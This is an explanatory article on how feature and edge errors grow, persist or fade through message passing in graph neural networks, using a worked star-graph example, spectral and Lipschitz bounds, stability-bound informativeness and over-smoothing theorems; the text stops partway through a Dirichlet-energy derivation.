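# How Errors Grow Through Message Passing in Graph Neural Networks

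## What do nodes exchange, and what counts as an error?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, such as atoms joined by bonds, accounts joined by friendships, or papers joined by citations. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. Each layer of the network computes new features for every node from the node's current features and those of its neighbours. Researchers call this repeated update message passing.

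This mixing lets a prediction about one node use information from the nodes around it, but it also lets errors spread. A wrong number at one node affects its neighbours' features after one layer and their neighbours' features after two, and the error can grow, persist or fade as it spreads. To determine which happens, we first need to define the reference from which the error is measured, what counts as one step, and what to compare the error's size with.

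### The update

In its general form, the update for a node $v$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \mathrm{UPD}\left(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{h_u^{(\ell)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

where $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the feature vector of $v$ after $\ell$ layers and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGG, the aggregation, merges the neighbours' features into one vector, and UPD combines that vector with the node's own features. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, define AGG on a multiset, an unordered collection that may hold repeats, so the result cannot depend on the order in which a program lists the neighbours. An older version, in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), is a little more detailed. It computes a separate message for every edge, from the features at both ends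 and any features of the edge itself, and then adds the messages up. At least eight earlier models fit that scheme.

Errors are easiest to follow in a simpler member of the family, the graph convolutional network (GCN), which comes from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). One line covers all nodes at once:

$$H' = \sigma(PHW)$$

$H$ is a table with one row per node and one column per feature, and $H'$ is the same table one layer later. The propagation matrix $P$ has one row and one column per node. Its entry in row $v$, column $u$ is the weight given to $u$'s features when computing $v$'s new ones, and it is zero where no edge links the two. $W$ is a matrix of learned weights that recombines the feature columns in the same way for every node. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into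 zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Multiplying by $P$ mixes nodes, and multiplying by $W$ mixes features within a node. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy on this separation, in which $P$ determines where information moves and $HW$ is the information that moves. After $L$ layers, a node's features depend on nodes up to $L$ edges away.

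### Three aggregation rules on a star

Take a graph with one hub and four leaves, each connected only to the hub. The hub has four neighbours, so its degree is 4, and each leaf has degree 1. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge links two nodes and 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of degrees. The usual choices of $P$ are these.

| Aggregation | $P$ | Weight from hub to leaf | Weight from leaf to hub |
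|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $A$ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | $D^{-1}A$ | 1 | 1/4 |
| Symmetric normalisation | $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Symmetric normalisation divides each message by the square root of the product of the sender's and receiver's degrees, here $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$. If each node has a single feature, with value 10 at the hub and 12, 12, 8 and 8 at the leaves, the hub's aggregate is 40 under sum, 10 under mean and 20 under symmetric normalisation. Each leaf's aggregate is 10, 10 and 5 respectively.

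None of these three matrices keeps a node's own features. The GCN adds a self-loop, an edge from each node to itself, before it normalises. The degrees on the star become 5 and 2, the weight between hub and leaf falls to $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32, and the hub keeps a fifth of its own value while each leaf keeps half. Other networks bring the node's own features back in the update step. GraphSAGE with mean aggregation appends them as extra columns, and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them to the neighbours' sum. Two papers can therefore both describe "mean aggregation on a star" and have different numbers in $P$.

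### How much can a matrix stretch a vector?

Since $P$ and $W$ are matrices, whether an error grows is partly a question of how matrices stretch vectors. One small example carries most of the vocabulary:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. $M$ sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0)$, so 0.5 is an eigenvalue, and $M$ has no other. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, here 0.5. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in one application. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $M^\top M$, where $M^\top$ is $M$ with rows and columns swapped (Caravelli, 2025, *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*). For $M$, the spectral norm is about 2.12.

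Although $M$ has a spectral radius of 0.5, it can lengthen a vector before shrinking it. Repeatedly applying $M$ to the vector $(0, 1)$, which has length 1, gives lengths of 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00 and 0.63. The length stays below 1 only from the fifth application on. The spectral radius determines the long-run rate of growth or decay, and the spectral norm limits how much a single application can lengthen a vector.

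Such matrices occur in practice. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) works out a two-by-two example from gradient descent with momentum, a training rule that carries part of each step over into the next. The matrix has a spectral radius below 1 and a spectral norm of about 5.1, and the norm of its powers stays above 1 for roughly 30 steps. A symmetric matrix's spectral radius equals its spectral norm, so a radius below 1 rules out this temporary growth. On the star, $P$ is symmetric under sum and symmetric normalisation but not under mean.

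A layer also contains $\sigma$, which is not a matrix. The Lipschitz constant extends the spectral norm to functions in general. It is an upper limit on how far the output can move per unit change in the input, and the actual movement can be far smaller. Multiplication by $M$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2.12, its spectral norm. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because it preserves the gap between two positive inputs and erases the gap between two negative ones.

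### The gap between two runs

Node error is the difference between two runs of the same network on the same nodes, one with some fault and one without:

$$E^{(\ell)} = \hat{H}^{(\ell)} - H^{(\ell)}$$

The hat marks values from the faulty run. The size of $E$ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The growth factor of a step is the size of $E$ after the step divided by its size before.

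A network that runs without any fault can still misclassify a node, even though its node error is zero. Error also depends on the reference it is measured against. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies networks that predict how a graph of agents and tools will change, and measures error as the size of the difference between predicted and true features. With the truth as the reference, whatever the model failed to learn counts as error from the first step.

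Everything in $H' = \sigma(PHW)$ except $\sigma$ can contain an error. In the earlier star example with mean aggregation, the hub's error-free value is 10.

- The inputs can be noisy. If the first leaf reads 16 where it should read 12, the hub gets 11, an error of 1.
- A neighbour can be missing, which changes $P$. Without the first leaf the hub averages 12, 8 and 8 and gets 9.33, although every number it still uses is correct.
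- The features can be old. Some training methods save time by reusing a stale embedding, a stored copy of a node's features from an earlier set of weights. If the copy for the first leaf holds 8 where current weights would give 12, the hub gets 9.
- The weights can differ from node to node. Suppose the last two leaves belong to an organisation whose $W$ is 1.1 while everyone else's is 1. They send 8.8 each, and the hub gets 10.4.

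Weights come to differ like this in federated learning, which trains one model on data that several participants, called clients, do not share. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes the standard method, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, as a series of communication rounds. In each round, a central server sends the current weights to a random subset of clients. Each of these clients takes a fixed number of gradient steps on its own data and returns the updated weights. The server then averages them in proportion to each client's amount of data to get the weights for the next round. For example, if a client with 300 examples returns 1.0 for a weight and one with 100 examples returns 2.0, the average is 1.25. Because clients' data differ in quantity and in kind, their weights diverge between averagings, which is known as client drift. With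 graph data, a client may hold whole graphs, such as a set of molecules, or one piece of a larger graph, in which case some of its nodes have neighbours on another client's machine. Federated-learning papers often call the server's averaging "aggregation" as well, but it combines weights, whereas message passing combines features.

### The shared part and the disagreement part

Suppose a fault adds 5 to the hub's feature and leaves the leaves alone. Written with the hub first, the error is $(5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Its average over the five nodes is 1, so it splits into

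$$(5,0,0,0,0) = (1,1,1,1,1) + (4,-1,-1,-1,-1)$$

The first piece is the shared part, which is equal at every node, and the second is the disagreement part, which differs between nodes. This split is an orthogonal projection, so the squared sizes of the two pieces add up to the squared size of the whole (Caravelli), here $25 = 5 + 20$. With several features per node, the same split applies to each feature column separately.

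The point of separating them is that mean aggregation treats them differently. The mean of equal numbers is that same number, so a shared error passes through the averaging unchanged, and only disagreement leaves the averaging anything to even out. (The same distinction, made for the features themselves, underlies over-smoothing, the loss of differences between nodes as a network gets deeper.)

Under symmetric normalisation a different pattern passes through unchanged, one in which each node's value is proportional to the square root of its degree. On the star without self-loops that pattern is $(2,1,1,1,1)$, and it takes over the role of the shared part:

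$$(5,0,0,0,0) = (2.5,\,1.25,\,1.25,\,1.25,\,1.25) + (2.5,\,-1.25,\,-1.25,\,-1.25,\,-1.25)$$

The squared sizes are now both 12.5. The same error is one-fifth shared under the first convention and half shared under the second, so a statement about how much of an error is shared needs to specify the aggregation rule.

### What counts as one step

The words "iteration" and "step" are used for largely unrelated processes. A layer is one application of the update, which changes the features but not the weights. Each layer normally has its own $W$. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* calls layers "time steps", though they need not correspond to time.

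A training round changes the weights, and the next pass through the network starts again from the input features. An error in the features computed during one pass therefore carries over only through the weights and any stored embeddings.

In each rollout step, the network runs all its layers once, and its prediction becomes its next input. Song and Cai write this as $\hat{G}_{k+1} = \mathcal{F}_\theta(\hat{G}_k, a_k)$, where $\hat{G}_k$ is the predicted graph at step $k$, $a_k$ is an action such as a tool call, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, which stay the same throughout. Their longest test horizon is 32 steps, which would mean 96 aggregations in a row for a network with three message-passing layers. In such a network, an error that doubles with every layer would grow eightfold with every rollout step, so a growth factor means little unless it is given as per layer or per step.

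### Three yardsticks

Even with the step fixed, whether the error grew depends on how one measures it. The measure can be the error's absolute size, its size relative to the features, or its size relative to the class signal, which is the part of the features that distinguishes one class from another. When the error is random noise, its size relative to the class signal is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio.

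The star shows how the three can change differently. The hub is still at 10 and the leaves at 12, 12, 8 and 8. The first two leaves belong to one class and the last two to the other, so the class signal is $(0, 2, 2, -2, -2)$, of size 4. A fault adds 1 to the hub. In the next layer, each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, with $W = 1$. Without the fault, the features become 50 at the hub and 22, 22, 18 and 18 at the leaves. The error of 1 stays at the hub and also reaches every leaf, so its size grows to $\sqrt{5}$.

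| Yardstick | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute size | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Relative to the features | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Relative to the class signal | 25% | 56% |

The features grow more than the error because the hub has collected the values of four leaves. The class signal does not change because the two classes' contributions cancel at the hub, and the hub sends the same value to every leaf. With $W = 0.1$ instead of 1, the absolute error would fall from 1 to 0.22 and the other two rows would stay the same. The absolute error can therefore shrink while the error more than doubles relative to the signal.

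The 56% is also not enough to determine whether any leaf changes class. After the layer, the error is entirely shared, with a value of 1 at every node. The two classes of leaves are therefore still exactly 4 apart, and a classifier that only compares leaves with one another would give the same answer as before. The leaves now have values of 23, 23, 19 and 19, so a classifier with a fixed cut-off at 20 would also give the same answer, but with a cut-off at 18.5 the last two leaves would change class.

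## When does a round of aggregation enlarge an error?

Take first a layer without a nonlinearity, so that $H' = PHW$. The faulty run enters it with $\hat{H} = H + E$, and the layer returns $P(H+E)W = PHW + PEW$. Subtracting the error-free run leaves

$$E' = PEW$$

The layer transforms the error the same way it transforms the features, so the resulting error depends on $P$, $W$ and the original error's pattern across nodes and columns, but not on the features.

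Multiplying by $P$ can lengthen a column of $E$ by at most the spectral norm $\|P\|$, and multiplying by $W$ can lengthen a row by at most $\|W\|$. A nonlinearity with Lipschitz constant $L_\sigma$ then widens the gap between the two runs by at most that factor, which gives

$$\|E'\|_F \le L_\sigma\,\|P\|\,\|W\|\,\|E\|_F$$

ReLU has $L_\sigma = 1$, so it never adds to the growth. The factors multiply over several layers. With $\|P\| = 2$ and $\|W\| = 0.6$ in every layer, an error can grow by a factor of up to 1.2 per layer and up to 6.2 over ten layers.

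Without $\|P\|$, this is the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary feedforward network, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives by multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Each layer in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) contains three nonlinear functions instead of one, so the factor for each layer includes the cube of their Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 1.1, the three functions contribute a factor of about 1.33 per layer.

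If the product is below one, the layer is a contraction, so every error shrinks. If it is above one, some errors may grow, and the star example shows that growth depends heavily on the error's pattern.

### What each rule does to an error on the star

This example uses the four-leaf star with $W = 1$ and no self-loops or nonlinearity. The initial error is 1, either at the hub or at every leaf. The total size is still the square root of the summed squares.

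| Aggregation | Error before | Error after | Largest error | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 at the hub | 1 at each leaf | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Sum | 1 at each leaf | 4 at the hub | 1 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| Mean | 1 at the hub | 1 at each leaf | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Mean | 1 at each leaf | 1 at the hub | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Symmetric | 1 at the hub | 0.5 at each leaf | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| Symmetric | 1 at each leaf | 2 at the hub | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

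Sum aggregation can increase both the largest error and the total error (the square root of the sum of squared errors). Under the mean rule, each node's new error is an average of its neighbours' errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The total can still grow. On a star with four leaves, each leaf's only neighbour is the hub, so all four leaves take on a full copy of the hub's error, which can double the total. Under symmetric normalisation, the total never grows, because the matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. But the largest error can grow. If every leaf is off by 1, the hub adds up four halves and ends with an error of 2. Both effects increase with the hub's degree. On a star with 100 leaves, the mean rule can multiply the total by 10, and symmetric normalisation can give the hub an error of 10 when every leaf is off by 1.

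The choice of measure depends on the purpose. In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) want a single guarantee for graphs of every size, so they measure a perturbation by its largest value at any node. They prove that for fixed depth and weights, a network that aggregates by mean, maximum or minimum, and then averages the nodes into one output for the graph, has a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the number of nodes. The same holds for a sum divided by the number of nodes in the graph. For a plain sum, they need the degrees to stay below a fixed limit, because in a star with 100 leaves, errors of 1 at the leaves add up to an error of 100 at the hub.

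The spectral norm of the sum matrix on the four-leaf star is 2, and both errors in the table grow by that factor. An error of 1 at a single leaf puts an error of 1 on the hub, so its size stays at 1. Errors of +1 at one leaf and −1 at another cancel at the hub. The growth factor can therefore be 2, 1 or 0, depending on the location and signs of the errors. A bound of 2 means that no error can more than double in one round, but a bound above 1 does not mean that every error will grow.

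### One step and many

Under the mean rule, an error of 1 on the hub grows to a total size of 2 when it moves to the leaves, then returns to 1 when the hub averages them, and this cycle repeats. Multiplying the spectral norm over ten layers gives an upper bound of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, but the actual size after ten layers is 1. The bound is far too high because it assumes the worst possible error at the start of every layer. The worst error for one step sits entirely on the hub, and that step moves it to the leaves, where the next step halves it.

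The spectral radius of this matrix is 1, and it sets the long-run growth rate because the $k$-th root of $\|P^k\|$ approaches the spectral radius as $k$ grows, for any matrix $P$. With the mean rule, we can also show directly that the error cannot keep growing. If we multiply each node's squared error by its degree and add the results, averaging never increases the total, on any graph. This is because the mean matrix becomes the symmetric one when each node's value is rescaled by the square root of its degree. On the star, a hub error of 1 contributes 4 to this weighted total, the same as four leaf errors of 1 combined. The norm of the error, which is the square root of the unweighted total, can therefore never exceed $\sqrt{d_{\max}/d_{\min}}$ times its starting value, however many layers follow. Here $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest degrees, so the limit on the star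 is 2.

The sum matrix is symmetric, so its norm and spectral radius are both 2 and the doubling continues. An error of 1 at every leaf becomes 4 at the hub, then 4 at every leaf, then 16 at the hub. An error of 1 at a single leaf becomes 1 at the hub, so it does not grow in the first layer. After that, its Euclidean norm doubles with each layer, starting when the hub passes an error of 1 to every leaf.

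When the graph's matrix is symmetric, this exactness extends to graph filters, which are polynomials in that matrix. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2021) shows that a filter's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value the polynomial takes on the matrix's eigenvalues. On the star, $A$ has eigenvalues 2, 0 and −2, so the filter $0.5I + 0.5A$ takes the values 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.5. The paper states the lemma for a family of size measures, the $p$-norms, but the proof uses a change of coordinates that preserves only Euclidean length. The lemma fails on the star when size is measured by the largest error at any node. It gives a constant of 2 for $A$, but an error of 1 on each of the four leaves produces an error of 4 on the hub.

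The spectral radius also has a limit as a guide to deep networks. It describes repeated use of one matrix. $P$ is normally the same in every layer, but $W$ is not, and two matrices with small radii can produce growth when they alternate:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

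Two weight matrices can each have a spectral radius of zero and still, when layers alternate between them, make an error in the first feature grow fourfold every two layers. When all layers of a linear network share one weight matrix $W$, the long-run growth rate is the spectral radius of the aggregation matrix $P$ times that of $W$. When the weight matrices differ, their norms still give a valid upper bound on growth. Training methods that limit the norm of each $W$ use this bound, though this has drawbacks.

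### Errors that enter at every layer

So far the fault has happened once, before the first layer. Often it recurs. Suppose an edge is missing, so that the faulty run uses $\hat{P}$ where the clean run uses $P$. For a linear layer the difference between the runs is now

$$E' = \hat{P}EW + (\hat{P} - P)HW$$

The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers. The second adds a new error, proportional to the features, in every layer because the edge is missing in every layer.

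Let $c$ be the growth factor per layer and $\varepsilon$ the largest fresh error a layer can add. Starting from no error, the size is at most $\varepsilon$ after one layer, $c\varepsilon + \varepsilon$ after two and $c^2\varepsilon + c\varepsilon + \varepsilon$ after three. After $L$ layers the sum is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{L-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{c^L - 1}{c - 1}$$

At $c = 1$ the fraction has no value, but the sum on the left is simply $L\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the results are:

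| Growth factor $c$ | 10 layers | 20 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| 1.2 | 1.30 | 9.33 | none |

Suppose each layer multiplies the error it receives by $c$ and adds a new error of $\varepsilon$. If $c$ is below one, the total approaches $\varepsilon/(1-c)$ as layers are added, because each layer shrinks the error it receives by a fixed share. With $c = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the total after ten layers is 0.22. More than half of that comes from the last three layers, and the first layer's 0.05 has shrunk to less than 0.01. With $c = 1.2$, the first layer's 0.05 grows to 0.26 by the tenth layer and makes up a fifth of the total. These figures are upper bounds, since new errors with opposite signs can partly cancel.

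*A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general solution to the recurrence, in which the growth factor and fresh error can differ between layers. *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2022) uses the same recurrence to compare a network on a randomly sampled graph with the same network on the distribution behind the sample. Each layer multiplies the existing gap by a constant and adds a new sampling error, because a finite set of neighbours only approximates the distribution. Stale embeddings similarly add fresh errors in each layer, while rollouts add them at each step, with a graph error amplification factor in place of $c$.

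### Wrong features and wrong edges

Arghal and colleagues distinguish stability to changes in the features from stability to changes in the graph, and the recurrence explains why the two kinds of theorem look different. A feature error enters once, and the layers multiply it. An edge error enters again at every layer. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, put both into one bound. Their network decides how a regulator should distribute capital among linked banks, and they want to know how far its node features can move when the balance sheets or the liabilities change. For $L$ layers, the bound is

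$$q^L\,\|X - \hat{X}\|_F + \alpha\,\frac{q^L - 1}{q - 1}\,\|A - \hat{A}\|$$

where $X$ holds the input features, $A$ the edge weights, $q$ is the growth factor per layer and $\alpha$ converts a change in the edges into a fresh error. For $q$ above one, both terms grow exponentially with depth. At $q = 1$ the feature term stays constant and the edge term grows linearly, and for $q$ below one the feature term fades while the edge term stays bounded.

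This edge term assumes an activation with bounded output, such as tanh, so the features cannot grow with depth and each layer adds a fresh error of the same maximum size. With ReLU, the features can grow by a factor of $q$ per layer. The fresh error in layer $t$ can then grow in proportion to $q^t$, and the remaining layers can multiply it by $q^{L-1-t}$. Each layer therefore contributes a term proportional to $q^{L-1}$, and summing over the $L$ layers makes the edge term proportional to $L\,q^{L-1}$. *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (2026) gives a bound of the same form, depth times an exponential in depth.

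How much the degrees matter depends on the aggregation rule. In Detering and colleagues' network, each node keeps its own features separately and aggregates incoming and outgoing neighbours separately. On an undirected graph with all edge weights equal to 1, their upper bound on the squared norm of this operation is $1 + 2d_{\max}^2$ for sum and $1 + 2d_{\max}/d_{\min}$ for mean. The bound for sum therefore grows with the highest degree, and the bound for mean grows as the degrees become more uneven. On the star, the formulas give norms of 5.7 for sum and 3 for mean, but a direct calculation gives 3 for both, so the bound for sum is nearly twice the true value. Mean aggregation did not consistently do better in their experiments, which they think may be because it is less able to tell neighbourhoods apart.

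A network's Lipschitz constant can grow with depth even when none of its functions enlarges differences between inputs. *Graph Representational Learning* (Maskey, Paolino and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference between two graphs by how much the trees of neighbours around their nodes differ. With respect to that distance, the Lipschitz constant of a sum-aggregating network contains a factor of 2 for every layer, on top of the constants of the message and update functions. Ten layers contribute a factor of 1,024 even if all those constants are 1.

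*Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) starts from an older bound for networks made of graph filters. The bound applies to relative changes in the graph, where weakly connected regions change less than strongly connected ones. It depends on the network's depth, the number of features per layer and how sharply the filter's response varies from one eigenvalue to the next. Claims that graph networks are stable to deformations of the graph go back at least to Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks*.

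*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) plots a bound on the effect of a shift between graph distributions. The bound rises linearly as the layers' Lipschitz constants go from 0 to about 1, and almost exponentially beyond that. It also rises with depth, which the paper links to the poor performance of deep networks in practice. But the plot shows values of the bound, not measured errors, and deep networks can do worse for other reasons, such as over-smoothing.

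### Does the bound beat a trivial one?

Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum standard for stability bounds in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*. For fixed features and weights, the outputs over all graphs with a given maximum degree lie in a bounded region, so changing one such graph into another cannot move the output further than the region's diameter. Under their standard, a stability bound is informative only if it is smaller than a bound on this diameter, which does not depend on how the graph changed.

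For a GIN, which adds the neighbours' sum to the node's own features, they take $q = 1 + d_{\max}$ when the node's own features have weight 1. Let $\delta$ be the spectral norm of the change in the adjacency matrix. With weight matrices of norm 1, the two bounds are

$$\text{stability: } \delta L\,q^{L-1}\|X\|_F \qquad\qquad \text{diameter: } 2q^L\|X\|_F$$

The first is smaller exactly when $\delta < 2q/L$. The weights and features cancel, so the condition depends only on the graph and the depth.

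Suppose the star again starts with 10 at the hub and 12, 12, 8 and 8 at the leaves, and we apply two GIN layers with weights of 1. The intact star ends with 130 at the hub and 72, 72, 68 and 68 at the leaves. If we first cut the edge to the first leaf, the star ends with 96 at the hub and 12, 60, 56 and 56 at the leaves. The differences are 34, 60, 12, 12 and 12, which have a Euclidean norm of 72. Here $\delta = 1$ and $q = 5$, so the stability bound is 227 and the diameter bound is 1,136. The stability bound is informative because it is a fifth of the trivial diameter bound, but it is still three times the actual change. It is loose partly because it uses $q = 5$, while the matrix that adds a node's own value to its neighbours' sum has a norm of 3 on this star. Using 3 would lower the bound to 136. At ten layers the bound contains the ninth power of $q$, so using 3 instead of 5 would lower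 it by a factor of about 99.

Gany and colleagues computed the ratio of the stability bound to the trivial one on real graphs after deleting a tenth of the edges at random, in the densely connected core, along heavily used paths, or with an adversarial method designed to damage predictions. They also deleted half of the edges along heavily used paths. On Cora, a citation network whose best-connected paper has 168 neighbours, the stability bound was at most 31% of the trivial one at up to eight layers, and it stayed informative up to depths of 27 to 90 layers, depending on the deletion. On MUTAG, a set of small molecules in which no atom has more than three neighbours, it was uninformative at eight layers for every kind of deletion, and at four layers when half of the edges along heavily used paths were deleted.

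A high maximum degree therefore makes the stability bound look better, because the trivial bound contains one more factor of $q$ and grows faster, even though sum aggregation becomes more sensitive. The result for Cora compares two worst cases, so errors there may still be large, and errors on MUTAG may be small despite the useless bound.

Edits chosen to change predictions need not be large in spectral norm. On Cora, adversarial deletions produced the smallest $\delta$ of all, 3.77, compared with 4.23 for random deletions and 9.20 for deletions in the core.

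For graph attention networks, which learn how much weight each neighbour gets, Gany and colleagues' bound is never informative. Their proof assumes that the attention weights of every node with a changed neighbourhood change as much as they possibly can, so adding or removing a single edge is enough to reach the trivial bound. In practice, the network may have given a lost neighbour almost no attention. The analysis therefore leaves open whether attention networks are sensitive to lost edges.

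### Average inputs instead of the worst one

All of these theorems allow for the least favourable features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, hold the change in the graph fixed and ask how far the output moves on average when the features are random. They need only the second-moment matrix $K$, whose entry for two nodes is the average product of their features. If $\Delta$ is the change in the propagation matrix, the expected squared change in the output of one linear filter is exactly

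$$\langle K, \Delta^\top\Delta\rangle$$

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up.

Suppose the star loses the edges to two of its leaves under sum aggregation, and each node's squared feature averages 1. The two leaves each lose the hub's value, which together adds 2 to the expected squared change. The hub loses the sum of the two leaves' values, which adds 2 plus twice their correlation. The total is 5 if the correlation is 0.5 and 3 if it is −0.5. The worst features of the same overall size would give 10. Losing two neighbours with similar values therefore changes the output more than losing two whose values tend to offset each other, but a bound that uses only the norm of $\Delta$ is the same in both cases.

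The same identity applies to errors in the features, with $P$ in place of $\Delta$ and the error's second moments in place of $K$. If every node on the star has an independent error of the same typical size, the root-mean-square total error changes by a factor of 1.26 under sum, 0.92 under mean and 0.63 under symmetric normalisation. The mean rule therefore slightly shrinks this kind of error, although it can double others. Chernikova, Laber and colleagues also treat noisy features as random in *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks*. They carry the moments of the features' distribution through the layers, using polynomial approximations to handle the activation functions.

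For several layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the exact formula with an upper bound. An earlier worst-case bound on the squared change grew with the square of the depth, while theirs has a factor that grows only linearly with depth. However, their proof treats the squared size of a sum as the sum of the squared sizes. This omits a cross term that is positive when the old and new errors point the same way, so the bound can fail. In a graph of ten nodes, all linked to one another and each with a feature of 1, two rounds of sum aggregation with weights of 1 give every node a value of 81. Deleting five edges that have no node in common leaves each node with eight neighbours instead of nine, and the final value drops to 64. The total size of the change is 54, which exceeds the stated bound of 40. The single-filter formula does not depend on the faulty step in the proof.

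Their experiments do not depend on it either. They compared three ways of choosing which edges to add or delete in the test graphs of trained networks: at random, by maximising the worst-case change, and by maximising the average-case change, $\langle K, \Delta^\top\Delta\rangle$. On MUTAG, the worst-case method changed the GCN's final features by 1.95, less than the 2.24 from random choice, and accuracy fell only from 70% to 69%. The average-case method changed them by 3.09, and accuracy fell to 43%. In five-layer GCNs with random weights, the average-case method still caused the largest changes at every layer, but its lead narrowed with depth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that over-smoothing and the formula's lower accuracy in deeper networks both contribute.

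Measured errors also depend on the aggregation rule. The GCN's propagation matrix has a norm of at most 1, while Zhang and colleagues bound the GIN's by the maximum degree. On Cora, their attack changed the GCN's features by 106 and those of a simplified GIN by about 43,600, with a spread of 33,000 between training runs. This ratio of about 400 overstates the relative difference, because a sum-aggregating network has larger features to begin with. The GCN's accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, and the GIN's from 75% to 57%. A larger change in features does not always reduce accuracy more. On MUTAG, the average-case attack changed the GIN's features more than three times as much as random edits did, but the GIN classified 77% of the molecules correctly after the attack and 71% after the random edits, a difference within the variation between training runs.

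## Does over-smoothing remove errors or spread them?

Repeated averaging makes the nodes' errors more alike, as it does their features, and leaves a common error at every node. An error that began at one node therefore shrinks there and spreads to all the others. How much of it remains depends on that node's degree and on the weights. Whether the remaining error matters depends on how much of the class signal survives the same averaging.

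### The theorems of 2018 to 2020

Li, Han and Wu named over-smoothing in 2018, in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*. They showed that the GCN's aggregation is a form of Laplacian smoothing, which moves each node's value towards its neighbours' values. They also proved that repeating this step endlessly makes the node features in a connected graph converge to similar values. On a small social network of karate club members, a few rounds of smoothing improved the separation between classes, but further rounds destroyed it.

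Their proof covers aggregation alone. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended it to GCNs with weights and ReLU. With self-loops, the pattern that symmetric normalisation leaves unchanged is proportional to $\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is a node's degree without the self-loop. On the star it is $(2.24, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41)$. Oono and Suzuki measure the distance $\mathrm{dist}(H)$ from the features to the nearest table whose columns are all multiples of the preserved pattern, and prove that

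$$\mathrm{dist}(H') \le \|W\|\,\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(H)$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of the weights, and $\lambda$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $P$ other than 1. In a connected graph with self-loops, $\lambda$ is below 1. On the star, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and −0.3, so $\lambda = 0.5$. If $\|W\|\lambda$ stays below a fixed number less than 1 in every layer, the distance shrinks exponentially, and nodes of equal degree become indistinguishable. In a graph with several disconnected components, each component keeps its own multiple of the pattern, so nodes end up differing only by component and degree.

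The result covers large weights on dense graphs because their $\lambda$ is small. For random graphs of $N$ nodes in which each pair is linked with probability $p$, Oono and Suzuki prove that the permitted weight norm grows roughly with the square root of the average degree $Np$.

Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, simplified the argument by tracking the Dirichlet energy instead of the distance:

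$$E(H) = \sum_{\text{edges } uv} \left\| \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{1+d_u}} - \frac{h_v}{\sqrt{1+d_v}} \right\|^2$$

The energy is zero exactly when the features follow the preserved pattern. For a layer with ReLU, the inequality is

$$E(H') \le \|W\|^2\,\lambda^2\,E(H)$$

The proof takes the layer's three operations in turn.

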